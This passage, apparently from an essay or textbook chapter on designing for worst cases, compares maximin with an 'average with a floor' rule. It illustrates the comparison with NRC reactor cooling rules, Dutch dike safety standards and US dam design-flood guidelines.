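Implausible scenarios are a related problem, because anyone can make the worst case worse by adding a scenario to the list. Gardiner's fourth condition is supposed to prevent this, but Sunstein observes that dismissing an outcome as unrealistic already means judging its probability. That judgement can be rough. If a planner is willing to say that a scenario's probability is far below g/(g + l), that scenario alone shouldn't force a change of design. Otherwise, it belongs on the list.

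### An average with a floor

One compromise is to set a floor and choose the design with the highest average payoff among those that never fall below it. In the water table, any floor above 10 and up to 45 selects B, as the earlier limit of 30 did.

Gardiner's third condition suggests setting the floor at the point where an outcome becomes unacceptable, such as too little water for drinking and hospitals. Engineers and residents can discuss that level without agreeing on how likely a drought is. A floor set at the best available worst case would reproduce maximin.

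Sunstein draws indirect support for this approach from experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer on how people choose to distribute goods and services. Most participants preferred the highest average that left nobody below a decent minimum to either the highest average overall or the best possible position for the poorest. A planner who has to defend a decision in public can use this as evidence of what people find acceptable, but it doesn't prove that the rule is rational.

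The floor is a strict cutoff, so a design scoring 44 fails even if its average is 20 points higher. Planners can check how much this matters by moving the floor slightly and seeing how much the average changes. A hopeless scenario like Adelaide's would leave no design above the floor. Regulators often avoid that problem by requiring a design to meet a limit with high probability instead of in every scenario.

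### Simulated accidents in nuclear reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used both approaches for the same safety system. If a large pipe breaks in a reactor, water escapes and an emergency system has to cool the fuel. Engineers can't test this by breaking pipes in a working plant, so the licence depends on simulation. The simulated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C).

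In 1974, US regulators required plants to use deliberately pessimistic modelling assumptions known as Appendix K. One of them, in the eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, is that the reactor had been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power or more. Research over the next decade showed that these assumptions together produced temperatures much higher than a real accident would. The NRC therefore changed its rule to also allow a realistic simulation (Federal Register, 1988), if the plant compared the results with experiments, estimated the uncertainty, and showed a high probability of staying within the limit. The NRC considered the 95th percentile adequate, and the 59-run rule is one way to estimate it.

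The new method is still partly worst-case. Plants must simulate enough breaks of different sizes and locations to find the most severe, up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe. The rule takes the maximum over the breaks and a high percentile over the uncertainties in the physics.

Existing plants were expected to gain up to about 5% more power, since their other equipment prevented larger increases. The NRC estimated that the extra electricity from a 5% increase would be worth between $18 million and $127 million per plant in present value. Some plants would also save several million dollars a year in fuel and operating costs. The expected loss of safety was small because a large break is so improbable that the choice of method has little effect on the risk to the public. In the break-even test, g was a known sum at each plant and p was tiny.

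One critic argued that the NRC was acting only to save money and that large safety margins do no harm. The NRC replied that Appendix K had been appropriate when little was known about the cooling systems, and that money spent on an unnecessary margin could do more for safety elsewhere. When asked whether plants should wait to raise their power until it had resolved all its open questions about severe accidents, the NRC answered that a 5% increase in radioactive material was negligible compared with the uncertainty about how much would escape. That argument is weak, because a small increase in harm is still an increase even if nobody can measure the total precisely. A better reason not to wait is that severe accidents are unlikely. The NRC also accepted that some plants might reduce the capacity of their cooling systems, and that the net effect on safety would differ from plant to plant.

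The same document gives three examples of how pessimistic assumptions can mislead:

- Research showed that one of the approved heat-transfer formulas, Dougall–Rohsenow, overestimated cooling in some conditions. The NRC let existing models keep it because their other assumptions were pessimistic enough to compensate.
- Small breaks are more probable than large ones but rarely set the limit for a design. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC wanted more realistic models of small breaks, because understanding likely accidents improves safety.
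- Limits based on a large break restricted how operators could arrange the fuel. Relaxing them would let operators reduce the neutron bombardment of the reactor vessel, which makes the vessel less likely to crack if cold water suddenly enters it.

Ten years later, most emergency cooling evaluations still used Appendix K rather than the realistic method (NRC, 1999). A plant whose power was limited by something other than the cooling analysis had little to gain from the extra work. Some operators preferred to relax a single pessimistic assumption. At Comanche Peak in Texas, a more accurate flow meter reduced the uncertainty in measuring power to about 1%, and the NRC (1998) considered a request to raise power by about 1% as a result, without repeating the cooling analysis. In June 2000, the NRC changed the rule so that other plants could also reduce the 2% margin assumed for this uncertainty.

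In July 2026, the eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* still allowed both methods, with the temperature limit unchanged. That month, following a presidential order to concentrate on "credible, realistic risks", the NRC proposed a much broader revision, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Applicants could propose replacing existing prescriptive acceptance criteria with ones that take probabilities into account, and would no longer always have to analyse the sudden ejection or drop of a control rod. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

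The NRC estimates the net savings to itself and the industry at $1.86 billion, or $802 million with future savings discounted at 7% a year. That figure is an estimate of g in the break-even test. The proposal's summary of costs and benefits gives no figure for l or p. In 1988, the NRC had years of research on one type of accident showing that the margin was too large. Each assumption that the new proposal would relax needs the same kind of evidence.

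### Dikes and dams

Dutch flood standards come close to an average with a floor. After a storm surge killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out how high a dike should be by weighing the cost of building it against the expected damage. Suppose each extra metre of dike costs k, a flood causes damage V, the yearly discount rate is δ, and the flood probability P falls with height h in proportion to e^{−αh}. Another metre is worth building as long as it saves more expected damage than it costs, so the best height is the one at which

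P = δk/(αV).

In an invented example, a metre costs €200 million, the discount rate is 3%, and each 0.7 metres reduces the flood probability tenfold, so α is about 3.3. The best flood probability is then about 1 in 11,000 a year if a flood would cause €20 billion of damage, and about 1 in 550 a year if it would cause €1 billion.

The formula gives people in less valuable areas weaker protection. Dutch law therefore adds a limit on individual risk. By 2050, nobody living behind the main flood defences should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. Under the economic standard, a resident of the €1 billion area with a 1% chance of dying if a flood happens would face a yearly risk of about 1.8 in 100,000, so the flood probability would have to fall to 1 in 1,000. Raising the dike by the 18 centimetres this requires would cost about €36 million and prevent about €27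 million of expected damage, for a net cost of about €9 million. In the €20 billion area, the economic standard already meets the limit, so the limit adds no cost.

The Dutch government used both tests, along with the risk of very large numbers of deaths, to set the standards that took effect in 2017. Each stretch of dike has a yearly flood probability above which its managers must report to the government so that reinforcement can begin in time. These thresholds range from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000, with 1 in 1,000,000 for the stretch protecting the Borssele nuclear power station. A government committee had recommended in 2008 making all existing standards ten times stricter. Carel Eijgenraam and colleagues calculated that stricter standards were economically worthwhile in only three regions, and that concentrating on those would save about €7.8 billion.

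Dam engineers have traditionally started from the worst case. For a dam whose failure would probably kill people, the standard US approach in the Federal Emergency Management Agency's 2013 guidelines on design floods is to pass the probable maximum flood safely. This is the flood that would result from the most severe combination of weather and ground conditions reasonably possible in the region. Engineers estimate the greatest possible rainfall, usually by taking the largest storms on record, increasing their moisture to a plausible maximum and moving them over the dam's catchment. They then simulate the resulting flood. Engineers don't need to estimate the flood's probability, which was an advantage when records were short and a failure could destroy a town.

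Worst-case design leaves out the probability of the worst case, which a break-even test needs. If a larger spillway costs $50 million and a dam failure would cause $10 billion of damage, then at a discount rate of 3% the spillway costs $1.5 million a year. It pays for itself if it prevents failures with a yearly probability of more than about 1 in 6,700. Placing a high value on lives lost would lower that threshold. Australian guidance has put the yearly probability of the probable maximum rainfall at about 1 in 10 million for small catchments and 1 in 10,000 for very large ones, so two dams designed for the same worst case can have levels of protection that differ a thousandfold.

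The US guidelines also let the owner design for a smaller flood if failure in a larger one would add little to the damage downstream, or use a risk analysis instead. In 2024, a committee of the US National Academies recommended changing the definition of probable maximum precipitation, which had been the greatest rainfall physically possible. Under the new definition, it would be an amount with an extremely low yearly probability of being exceeded in a stated climate, and someone would have to choose that probability.
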